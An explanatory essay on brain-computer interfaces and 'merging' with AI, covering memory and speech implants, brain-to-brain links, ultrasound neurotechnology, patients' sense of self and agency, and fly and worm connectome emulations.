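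Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their codes was low. They also tested random stimulation on only a few trials in five patients, so the study gives limited evidence that the effect depended on the particular patterns. The electrodes at most helped the hippocampus store a picture that the participant was looking at the whole time, so even a perfect result would not mean that the implant had inserted a memory. Another recent review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory devices "still largely exploratory", which seems right.

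### Three brains and a falling block

If an AI can be joined to a brain, perhaps two brains can be joined to each other. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) linked people in pairs. When one person imagined moving a hand, scalp electrodes detected this, and a magnetic pulse to the other person's motor cortex made that person's hand move. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to three people, and people often describe their experiment as an early network of minds.

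Fifteen healthy volunteers, in five groups of three, played a simple version of Tetris from separate rooms. In each group, two senders could see whether a falling block had to be turned to fit the gap below. The receiver saw the block but not the gap, and had to decide whether to turn it. A sender answered "yes" by looking at a light flashing 17 times a second, or "no" by looking at one flashing 15 times a second. Activity in the visual cortex matches the rate of such flashes, so scalp electrodes could show which light the sender was watching. A magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head then fired either strongly enough to cause a phosphene (a perceived flash of light), meaning "yes", or too weakly to cause one, meaning "no". The receiver also chose by looking at flashing lights, and everyone got a second round to correct mistakes.

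On average, the groups made the right move in 13 of 16 trials (81.25%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The software falsified one sender's answers in 10 of the 16 trials, and receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender.

Each pulse carried at most one bit. The information that got through, measured as mutual information between the sender's and receiver's decisions, was 0.336 bits per exchange for the good sender and 0.051 for the bad one. Small samples inflate this measure, by an amount Jiang and colleagues estimate at 0.045 bits and call negligible, but subtracting it leaves the bad sender with only 0.006 bits. Over the 32 exchanges of a session, the good sender sent roughly 11 bits before the correction, about as much as one or two English words. Safety rules required eight seconds between pulses, which alone limited the receiver to about an eighth of a bit per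 second.

The speed could improve, but a more important limitation for merging is that no thought crossed from one head to another. The senders chose a light with their eyes, and the receiver noticed a flash and remembered what it meant. A lamp in the receiver's room could have conveyed the same information. The experiment does show that a person can learn to use a signal that bypasses the eyes and ears.

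### Merge Labs: molecules and ultrasound

Merge Labs, which Altman helped to found, wants to use technologies that "connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes", according to a staff blog post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI was joining the company's first funding round and would help build AI models for the research. The round raised $252 million from investors also including Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

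The plan involves both reading from the brain and writing to it. Ultrasound can already read brain activity indirectly, by bouncing sound waves off moving red blood cells to track blood flow, which rises where neurons are more active. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the resolution at about a tenth of a millimetre, but blood flow responds one to two seconds after the neurons do. T15's speech decoder, by comparison, produces new probabilities every 80 milliseconds. Reading blood flow might reveal which task someone is doing, but it could hardly keep up with their speech.

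Bone also interferes with ultrasound imaging. *Functional Ultrasound Imaging of Auditory Responses in Comatose Patients* reports responses to sound in three patients, all of whom were missing part of the skull. Forest Neurotech, the non-profit from which Merge grew, detected signals related to hearing in people with brain injuries, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). A rival, Bridge Neurotech, wants to read brain activity through the intact skull with a wearable device. It was enrolling healthy adults for its first human study in October 2026, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*.

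The molecules are meant to remove the delay. Merge's founders told Core Memory that they want proteins inside neurons to make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. Merge co-founder Mikhail Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech has spent years working on one candidate, gas vesicles, which are air-filled protein shells that some microbes use to float. *Ultrasonic Reporter of Kinase Activity* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from that laboratory, describes shells engineered to respond to an enzyme called protein kinase A. When the enzyme is active, a stiffening protein comes off the shell, so the shell flexes more easily and its distinctive ultrasound echo grows 4.5-fold in one version and 12.9-fold in another.

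This worked in purified samples, and the faster version also worked in cultured human kidney cells. But the echo took two to three hours to become detectable and about eight to peak, far too slow to follow spikes. Judging the sensor as a brain interface would be unfair, since it was designed for studying cell chemistry, and the same laboratory has made another that responds to calcium, which follows neural firing more closely. Still, the delay gives an idea of how much progress is still needed.

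To send signals into the brain, other laboratories have used gas vesicles to make neurons sensitive to sound. *Ultrasound-Assisted multimodal neuromodulation via nanosystems* describes a 2021 experiment in which cultured neurons surrounded by the vesicles responded in time with ultrasound pulses, while neurons without them barely reacted. *Targeted Mechanogenetics to Modulate Specific Deep Neural Circuits* describes a later study in living mice that also added a gene for a pressure-sensitive channel, so that only the engineered neurons should respond. The study found that the vesicles lowered the sound pressure required.

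Doctors have tried ultrasound alone in people. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) mentions a study in which a single 20-minute session aimed at a reward centre reduced opioid craving for up to 90 days. Under good conditions the beam narrows to a few millimetres, a region with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Ultrasound is therefore a gentler form of deep brain stimulation that at present conveys no more information to the brain.

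No one has yet combined these parts in a person. Core Memory reports that no existing gene therapy would spread widely enough through an adult brain, and that a dose might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first devices might sit on the membrane around the brain, which would require opening the skull. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* says, citing Nature, that the ultrasound technology will take decades to develop, while Merge's founders speak of "many years".

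### Growing new brain tissue

Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, proposes using young brain tissue instead of electronics to replace the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. Surgeons would replace a small piece at a time, waiting for the new tissue to connect and learn from its surroundings before moving on to the next. Hébert's main evidence that this could preserve a person's abilities comes from slow-growing brain tumours, which sometimes destroy a region without much loss of function, apparently because other regions have had time to take over its work.

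In 2024 Hébert joined ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds high-risk medical research. The agency then set up a programme called FRONT to repair neocortex. The programme's official purpose is to treat damage from strokes and other brain disease. Hébert himself hopes, in the longer term, to defeat ageing by replacing healthy tissue.

Work in animals has got as far as grafts that survive and join in:

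- Quezada, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue*, a study from Hébert's laboratory, filled holes in the cortex of adult mice with cells from mouse embryos. Blood vessels grew through the grafts within a week. Within a month the new neurons were active, and they sent fibres to appropriate parts of the brain and responded to things the mouse saw.
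- Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, put small balls of human brain tissue, grown from stem cells, into newborn rats. The human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, and activating them with light could prompt a trained rat to seek a reward.
- Jgamadze, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Structural and functional integration of human forebrain organoids with the injured adult rat visual system*, grafted similar tissue into adult rats with damaged visual cortex. Some of its neurons responded to patterns on a screen.

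A graft could respond to a picture without being useful to the animal. Quezada and colleagues wrote that no one had yet shown that the circuits in cortical grafts encode something useful to their host. Hébert's plan also requires a learned skill or memory to move into the new tissue before the surgeon removes the old tissue that held it. No published animal experiment appears to have shown such a transfer.

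In people, surgeons have grafted neurons for Parkinson's disease since the 1980s. Tabar and colleagues (2025), in *Phase I trial of hES cell-derived dopaminergic neurons for Parkinson's disease*, gave 12 patients cells grown from embryonic stem cells. Scans suggested that the cells survived for 18 months, and movement improved on average in the higher-dose group, though there was no sham surgery for comparison. These cells mainly have to supply a missing chemical, whereas neocortex has to hold what someone has learned. No published trial has replaced even one piece of a person's neocortex with new tissue, let alone piece after piece. The schedule is also daunting, since human neurons take many months or years to mature. If each operation replaced 2% of the neocortex and the patient needed a year to recover and relearn, the whole job would take 50 years. (Whether the patient at the end would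 be the same person is a separate argument.)

Biohybrid implants combine the two approaches by carrying living neurons on an electronic device. *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior* (2024), from the company Science Corporation, describes one in mice. The researchers altered neurons to fire in response to light, loaded them into tiny wells and laid the device on the brain's surface. The neurons grew into the tissue below, and the mice learned to use the activity triggered by the lights as a cue in a task. This design could avoid the spread of current and much of the scarring, because the implanted neurons connect to the brain through ordinary synapses. Engineers would still need to work out which signals to send, and they can't choose which cells the new fibres connect to.

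### More than a faster screen and keyboard

People experience most of the signals that implants have sent into the brain so far as sights, sounds or sensations that they then have to interpret, as they would with a screen or loudspeaker. Suppose you are planning a trip and an AI finds that the ferry does not run on Sundays. You could read this on a screen or, less comfortably, on a phosphene display on the visual cortex. For the link to amount to a merger, you would have to just know it, as you know your own address, and it would have to affect the rest of your planning, so that you noticed at once that the hotel booking was wrong.

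To do that, an implant would have to write facts without a prearranged signal for each one, and connect them with what the person already believed. The AI would also need to read unfinished thoughts, not just attempted speech, to know which fact the person wanted. Researchers could test the writing by picking one of a thousand unfamiliar facts at random, sending it through the implant without causing any flash, sound or touch, and asking a question that can be answered only by reasoning from that fact. Success would involve only about 10 bits, but we would learn more about merging from it than from a megabit of tones. The memory prosthesis comes closest, with five broad categories of picture that the patient was already looking at.

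Plasticity might offer an easier way than working out the brain's own code. Fluent readers hardly notice letters, and people with cochlear implants learn to hear speech in a signal that may at first sound like noise. With enough practice, an artificial code might also come to feel like thinking. But it would probably have the same limits as reading and listening, so it might feel more intimate than a screen without being much faster.

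Altman may not want a device that sends signals into the brain. Buntz (2025), in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, describes his interest in a read-only link, in which he thinks of something and ChatGPT responds. Such a link would avoid the dangers of letting an AI write to someone's brain, but the answer would have to come back through a screen or an earphone.

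## Case studies of how implants change a person's agency and sense of self

The best-known report of someone merging with a machine involves a read-only implant that showed its results on an external display, much like the link Altman describes. Rita Leggett, an Australian, had lived with severe epilepsy since early childhood. In November 2010, at 49, she joined the first human trial of a seizure-predicting device made by the company NeuroVista.

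### A warning light that "became me"

Leggett's surgeon laid 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain and ran wires under her skin to a transmitter in her chest. After about half a dozen seizures, computers had learned which patterns of brain activity came before one. From then on, a red light on a handheld unit warned her about 15 minutes before a seizure, according to Kenneally's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021) in The New Yorker. She then took an anti-seizure drug. She had been having about three seizures a month but had none during the two-year trial, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (2023).

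The device sent nothing into her brain and informed her only through the colour of a light, yet she told Kenneally, "We became one." She could drive, take a bath safely and make plans without allowing for the next seizure. She also married a man she met through online dating. So feeling merged with a machine takes almost no bandwidth, which fits poorly with Musk's view that a merger is mostly a matter of bandwidth. The feeling is also poor evidence of a merger in the strict sense, since the device never took part in her thinking.

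NeuroVista spent $70 million and then ran out of investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her the implant had to come out, because its battery would last only three years and nobody would be left to deal with a broken lead or an infection. She tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to give hers up. Years later she said of the device, "It's like it's there but it's not there."

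*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on six years of interviews with a woman whose brain implant was removed. The paper reports that the implant strengthened her sense of being an agent, someone who decides and acts, and made that sense continuous, which it had not been before. Removing the implant left her with lasting trauma. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook argue that the removal took away capacities she had gained only with the device, and that this may have infringed her rights. Ienca has compared it to taking out someone's organ without consent.

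A simpler explanation is that Leggett was happy to be free of seizures. The Day, a news site for schools, suggests this and quotes the neuroethicist Judy Illes as doubting that such implants change who a person is. Later events give some reason to think there was more to it. Star-Telegram reports that the seizures came back after the device was removed. By the time of Kenneally's article, Leggett had learned to notice a "flip-floppy" feeling before a seizure, took a pill when she felt it, and was free of seizures again. Yet she still wept over the device and said she would love another. She was not always sure of the feeling, and sometimes asked her husband whether to take the pill. She may have missed the certainty that the device's light had given her.

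Her account also relies entirely on memory. Gilbert first contacted her in 2015, two years after surgeons removed the implant, and grief may have changed how she remembered living with it, even if she was honest.

### The same device in other people

Fifteen people received the NeuroVista implant. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of them for *Embodiment and Estrangement*, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One of these added, "I don't think it changed me as a person". A fifth ignored the warnings and carried on as usual. Only one, evidently Leggett, described the device as part of herself.

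The sixth participant had a terrible time, and her story matches that of Hannah Galvin, a former dancer who joined the trial at 22 and had coped with epilepsy mostly by pretending it did not exist. Her unit flashed almost constantly. She assumed it was faulty, but it was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. According to Briefly's *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'*, she came to feel that "there's somebody in my head and it's not me", and she became depressed. She was relieved when the implant was removed, but her confidence stayed low for some time and she no longer wanted to leave home.

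Galvin and Leggett had the same hardware, and it worked in both cases. Their experiences seem to have differed because Leggett saw each warning as a chance to prevent a seizure, whereas Galvin got more warnings than anyone could act on, about an illness she did not want to think about.

Interviews like these can show that an experience occurs and how the person understands it. One clear case is enough to show that someone can come to feel this way about a machine. But six volunteers are too few to show how common the experience is, and without a comparison group we cannot separate the effect of the implant from the effect of having fewer seizures. Gilbert and colleagues say that their results do not generalize, and that they should also have interviewed relatives, who may notice changes that the patient does not.

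Patients and doctors can also disagree about removing an implant that seems to be doing harm. In 2013 a woman wrote to Gilbert about the deep brain stimulation (DBS) implant she had received in BROADEN, the unsuccessful depression trial. After surgery she felt detached from herself and became suicidal. Kenneally reports that the woman's doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought it might still help. They told her she was not competent to decide, though Gilbert found her long emails perfectly rational.

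Consent forms handle such situations badly, because people sign them before they know what the device will come to mean to them. *Consent in flux* (2026) argues that losing a device is like replacing a broken keyboard if the person regards it as a tool, but not once it has become part of how they act. Legal protection is patchy. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) reports that Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. But *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (2025), a systematic review, finds growing recognition that existing law may not cover the harms of removal.

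### Does brain stimulation change personality?

NeuroVista's implant could affect its users only through the information it gave them. DBS acts on the brain directly, so personality changes are less surprising, and patients and their families have reported striking ones. Kenneally describes a woman who felt 15 years younger after surgery, tried to lift a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. Another woman became so impulsive that her family said they grieved for the person she had been.

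The figures that have caused most alarm come from a French team's 2006 study of people with Parkinson's disease. Two years after surgery that had gone well medically, 65% had been through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship, and 64% wanted to leave their careers. One patient felt like an electronic doll. But the team followed only 29 people and had no comparison group, and a marriage organized around one partner's illness may fail when the illness recedes, whatever caused the improvement. (Doctors also usually reduce Parkinson's drugs after the operation, and those drugs affect mood and impulse control themselves.)

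Gilbert's interviews with DBS patients also suggest that the electrode is not the only reason patients feel estranged from themselves after surgery. According to Farsight, a magazine on future studies, his paper *I Miss Being Me* found that the more patients' illness had alienated them before surgery, the more estranged from themselves they felt afterward.

In 2018, Gilbert and two colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found that the growing theoretical literature on DBS and the self rested on very few original studies of patients, with writers citing one another's worries. *Neurotechnology* (2017), a review, calls extreme cases of such changes very rare, but adds that patients may have to get used to switching between different states of their own personality at the push of a button.

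Bad outcomes may also be under-reported. Gilbert told Kenneally that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did badly, that he knows of several who killed themselves after receiving an implant, and that companies don't have to publish failed trials. Nobody has a good estimate of how often DBS changes people. Ethicists may have exaggerated the rate, while some of the worst cases may be missing from the clinical literature.

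Researchers could get better evidence by turning the stimulator on and off for weeks at a time, without telling the patient or the family when it was on, and asking both to rate the patient's character. This would not work well for Parkinson's, because changes in the tremor would reveal whether the stimulator was on, but it might work for conditions in which the effect builds up slowly. *Subject and family perspectives from the central thalamic deep brain stimulation trial* partly follows this approach by interviewing both people who had volunteered for DBS after a brain injury and ten relatives. Most participants and families wanted counselling to help them adjust.

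### Who moved the hand?

The sense of agency is the feeling that you are causing an action. In interviews, people describe it in general terms, covering months or years. In a laboratory, researchers can test it one movement at a time by making the machine do something the user didn't intend.

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) tested whether a man paralysed by a neck injury felt that he was generating the movements his implant produced. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex and two years' practice with the system. When he tried to move his right hand, a decoder identified the intended movement, and electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles carried it out. On each trial he attempted one of four actions: opening the hand, closing it, bending the thumb or straightening it. On half the trials the system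 produced the opposite action. Afterwards he answered yes or no to the question "Was it you who generated the movement?" and rated his confidence.

In one experiment he saw the result only on a virtual arm, displayed over his own hidden arm. He said yes on 93.8% of trials when the virtual hand did what he had tried to do and on 5.2% when it did the opposite. In a second experiment his real hand moved, and he could feel it but not see it. The figures were 97.5% and 8.8%. A third experiment set sight and feeling against each other:

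| Virtual hand he saw | Real hand he felt | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
| Opposite | As intended | 68.9% |
| As intended | Opposite | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

The third row is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to rely on a user's feeling of control. His real hand did the opposite of what he had attempted, yet when the virtual hand moved as he intended, he said the movement was his about half the time. He may sometimes have meant the virtual hand, since the question did not specify which. Still, his answers tracked whether what he perceived matched what he wanted, and he had no other way to check what the machine had done.

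The movements the machine produced also changed the brain signals it was reading. Before his hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Afterwards it looked more like the movement the stimulator had produced, even when that was the opposite of what he intended. The decoder was more accurate when he felt in control, but much of this difference came from the feedback. When Serino and colleagues compared trials with the same mixed feedback, accuracy was clearly linked to felt control in only one of the two mixed conditions.

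A person's sense of when they decided to act can also shift. In Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues' *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025), the participant watched a dot circle a clock face and reported where it was when he first intended to close his hand. When the researchers disabled the stimulator, so that his hand stayed still, he placed his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than he did when the hand moved. He had already made the decision before the hand moved or stayed still, so his report must have depended partly on what happened afterwards.

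In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) looked at the moments before a movement instead. When sight and feeling conflicted, the timing of a slow rhythm in the motor cortex a quarter of a second before the hand moved helped to predict whether the participant would say yes. They found a similar link in 30 healthy people who wore scalp electrodes and imagined closing a virtual hand. The volunteers did not know that the interface was a sham on two-thirds of the trials. They had no control on those trials, but their ratings of how much control they had still varied from trial to trial.

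All the implant results in these three papers come from the same man. He was exceptionally practised, and Serino and colleagues warn that his injury may have reorganized his brain. One participant is enough to show that a person's sense of agency can fail to match what the machine is doing. It is unknown how easily this would happen in other users, though the sham trials suggest he is not a rare exception.

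### Who wrote the sentence?

A speech implant can make far more kinds of mistakes than an implant that opens and closes a hand, and its wrong sentences can still read well. T15, the man with ALS, uses a speech implant that relies on a language model to choose his words. He told the researchers that about 8% of his everyday sentences, some 14,000 in all, were wrong. One began sensibly and ended with a wish for "the premium waters for the anna doll".

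Nonsense like that is harmless because everyone can spot it. The sentences he rated "mostly correct" and left unchanged are harder cases. When he did use the correction screen, he changed about one word in eight, according to Card and colleagues. A tired user may well let a wrong word pass, and the listener will take it as the user's own.

Approving a sentence is also different from composing it. People who sign letters drafted by an assistant take responsibility for them, but the letters are poor evidence of how the signer thinks. Today's speech decoders are fairly close to dictation, but a system that finished the user's sentences or offered whole replies to choose from would be much more like the assistant who drafts letters.

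Users' own sense of agency may not show how much the machine contributed. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), seven people using a scalp headset all reported only partial or low control, and some gave the computer part of the credit. They noticed its contribution because control was poor. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that a mismatch between brain signals and the resulting movement usually weakens the sense of agency, but that the feeling can survive if the mismatch corrects a badly controlled action. A language model makes this kind of correction when it tidies up a garbled sentence, so if the result carries over to speech, users will be least likely to notice the machine's contribution when it helps them most.

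Information theory offers a measure that does not depend on feelings. Let p(sentence | context) be the probability that the language model gives a sentence from the conversation so far, and p(sentence | context, brain) the probability once the brain signals are included. The brain's contribution in bits is then

log₂ [p(sentence | context, brain) / p(sentence | context)]

Suppose the model alone gives a sentence a 1 in 1,024 chance, so that identifying it takes 10 bits of information. If the brain signals raise that chance to 1 in 2, they have supplied 9 of the 10 bits. If the model had started at 1 in 4 and the signals had raised the chance to 1 in 2, they would have supplied only 1 of 2 bits, and the sentence would depend much more on the model's guess.

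The measure tracks where the information came from, which is not quite the same as authorship. A "yes" to an offer of coffee carries at most one bit of information, yet it may be entirely the speaker's own. A model trained on someone's past conversations would also predict that person's words better, so the brain's share would fall even though the predictions came from the person's own earlier words. The score is more useful for comparing systems, or for flagging sentences that came mostly from the model so that the user can check them.

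To check which decoded words come from the user, researchers could run the same recorded brain signals through several language models. Words that stayed the same would probably come from the user, and words that changed with the model would not. Researchers could also adapt Serino's method to speech by occasionally replacing a decoded sentence with a plausible alternative and asking, "Is that what you meant to say?" The share of replacements that users accepted would show how reliable their approval is. Participants would have to agree to this beforehand, and the altered sentences should never reach anyone they are talking to.

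## Emulations of worm, fly and mouse brains

Users of a speech implant cannot always tell how much of a sentence came from the language model, and brain emulations raise a similar problem. When a simulated fly walks to its food, the behaviour may come from the animal's neural wiring or from software engineers added around it.

Models of small animals' brains are the most direct evidence so far on scan-and-copy uploading. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 and a mouse's about 70 million, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

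### From a wiring diagram to a running model

A connectome lists how many synapses each neuron makes onto every other neuron. To run it, modellers have to add a rule for how a neuron responds to input. Most choose the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which input pushes a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly:

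dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the push from incoming synapses, also in millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds (ms) and sets how slowly the voltage responds and leaks away. τ is 5 ms and sets how quickly the push fades. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps 1.8 ms later by

w = ±0.275 mV × number of synapses

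with a plus sign if the upstream neuron is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires. Its voltage then drops back to −52 mV, g returns to zero, and for 2.2 ms nothing can move the voltage.

Suppose an excitatory neuron makes 100 synapses onto the one we are watching, and its spikes take effect at 0 and 10 ms:

| Time | Event | g (mV) | v (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
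| 0 ms | First spike adds 100 × 0.275 | 27.5 | −52.0 |
| 5 ms | Push fades, voltage climbs | 10.1 | −48.2 |
| 10 ms | Just before the second spike | 3.7 | −47.7 |
| 10 ms | Second spike adds another 27.5 | 31.2 | −47.7 |
| 13 ms | Voltage reaches the threshold and the neuron fires | 0 | −52.0 |

The first spike alone would have raised the voltage to only about −47.7 mV. The second makes the target neuron fire because the effect of the first has not yet leaked away. If an inhibitory neuron with 40 synapses had acted at the same moment as the second spike, the voltage would have peaked near −45.8 mV and the target neuron would not have fired. A single spike would need about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire on its own.

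### What the 91% and 95% figures measure

Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same resting voltage, threshold and delays. They classified each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on its neurotransmitter, which software had predicted from images of its synapses. The only value they chose freely was the strength of each synapse, which they set at 0.275 mV so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They then ran the model without any training.

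The feeding neuron, MN9, helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats through. In the model, sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, they activated MN9 in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. For each type, the researchers bred flies in which red light would switch those neurons on, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them produced it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

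This is probably the source of the figure in the press. *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a company announcement reposted by Human Progress, says the model predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy". If so, the figure is a score on 106 yes-or-no questions about one movement, not a measure of everything a fly does, and answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. A better summary is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, with one false alarm.

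The 91% figure in the paper is the share of 164 predictions, about feeding and grooming the antennae, that agreed with experiments. The share drops to 84% without the 106-type screen, where "no" was very often the right answer.

A few of the predictions are more impressive than either percentage. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not strongly enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both points. The model also correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons in the antennae would not excite a grooming neuron, despite making 78 synapses directly onto it.

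So researchers can infer from wiring alone a surprising amount about which neurons drive which. But Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and they tested each pathway separately with the rest of the brain silent, whereas a living fly's brain is always active.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Worm models still reproduce only specific behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, although the worm ought to be easier to emulate than the fly or mouse. The worm's connectome dates from 1986, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the laboratory that mapped it.

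*OpenWorm*, an overview of a long-running open-source project, describes connecting a model of the worm's neurons to a simulated body that moves through fluid or gel. BAAIWorm, published in December 2024, is more detailed. It divides each neuron into compartments, includes both electrical and chemical connections, and drives 96 muscles. As the simulated worm moves, the food concentration around it changes, which changes the input to its neurons. The published paper models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, although the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* says the model covers all of them.

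The team adjusted the strengths and delays of BAAIWorm's connections until its neurons matched electrical recordings, so the model relies on more than the wiring diagram. This makes sense because most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, and the anatomy poorly predicts how activity spreads when researchers stimulate them one at a time. Shiu and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to chemicals that travel between neurons outside the synapses, which a connectome cannot show.

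### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, cleans itself and eats slices of banana. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it. A couple of days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful. The company had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. (Shiu now works at Eon.) The two run in a loop:

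1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 ms.
3. The software reads a handful of neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. One stands for walking forward, two for steering, one group for grooming, and MN9 for feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the command for 15 ms. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

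The controllers in the last step had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's model included none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, which turn commands into leg movements. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They also call the activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced the simulated fly's behavior.

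The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a simple script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking can turn almost any signal, even the output of another animal's brain, into something that looks like behaviour. Researchers have made a simulated fly walk using a worm's wiring, by training a separate network to translate the worm signals into leg movements.

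The video can't show whether Eon's brain model was doing anything useful. Eon could have tested this by swapping in a scrambled connectome and checking whether the fly still found the banana.

Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as is any model that uses real anatomy. Kenneth Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, takes uploading seriously as a goal. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had warned the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence.

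### The male fly connectome and the games

Eon's model lacked a nerve cord because it was built on Shiu's, which uses a connectome of the brain alone. Two newer maps, both first posted in early versions in 2025, cover the brain and the nerve cord together. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published the final map of a female fly in a journal in June 2026, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the final map of a male on 3 September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The male map has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to MRC LMB. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million synaptic connections in it and call it the largest brain map so far by number of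 neurons.

The male fly data are free to download, and within days people were using them to play video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports versions of Doom and Super Mario 64. In the Doom version, according to its developer in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity works the controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine neurons as a kind of punishment. In the Super Mario 64 version, Mario jumps around and keeps bumping into walls.

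The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the source code where he could find it, and concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) that most of the demonstrations show no full loop from sensing to acting. The fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had trained so heavily on one track that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible, trainable program on top of the connectome, and that program can learn the game by itself. Still other projects used backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to change the connection strengths until the output was right. The resulting network no longer has the fly's connection strengths, and Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point".

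Mineault was pleased to see the public playing with real data, but said that getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome was still a research problem.

### A fly that finds its way by its own wiring

A month later, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, largely solved that problem for one behaviour. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took the female map of 172,433 neurons, kept Shiu's settings unchanged and put the network in the NeuroMechFly body. Smells and looming objects determined how the sensory neurons fired, and the firing of leg neurons in the nerve cord set the gait. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, searched nine arenas with walls and 32 sources of odour.

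| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Partners shuffled, connection counts and signs kept | 5.80 |
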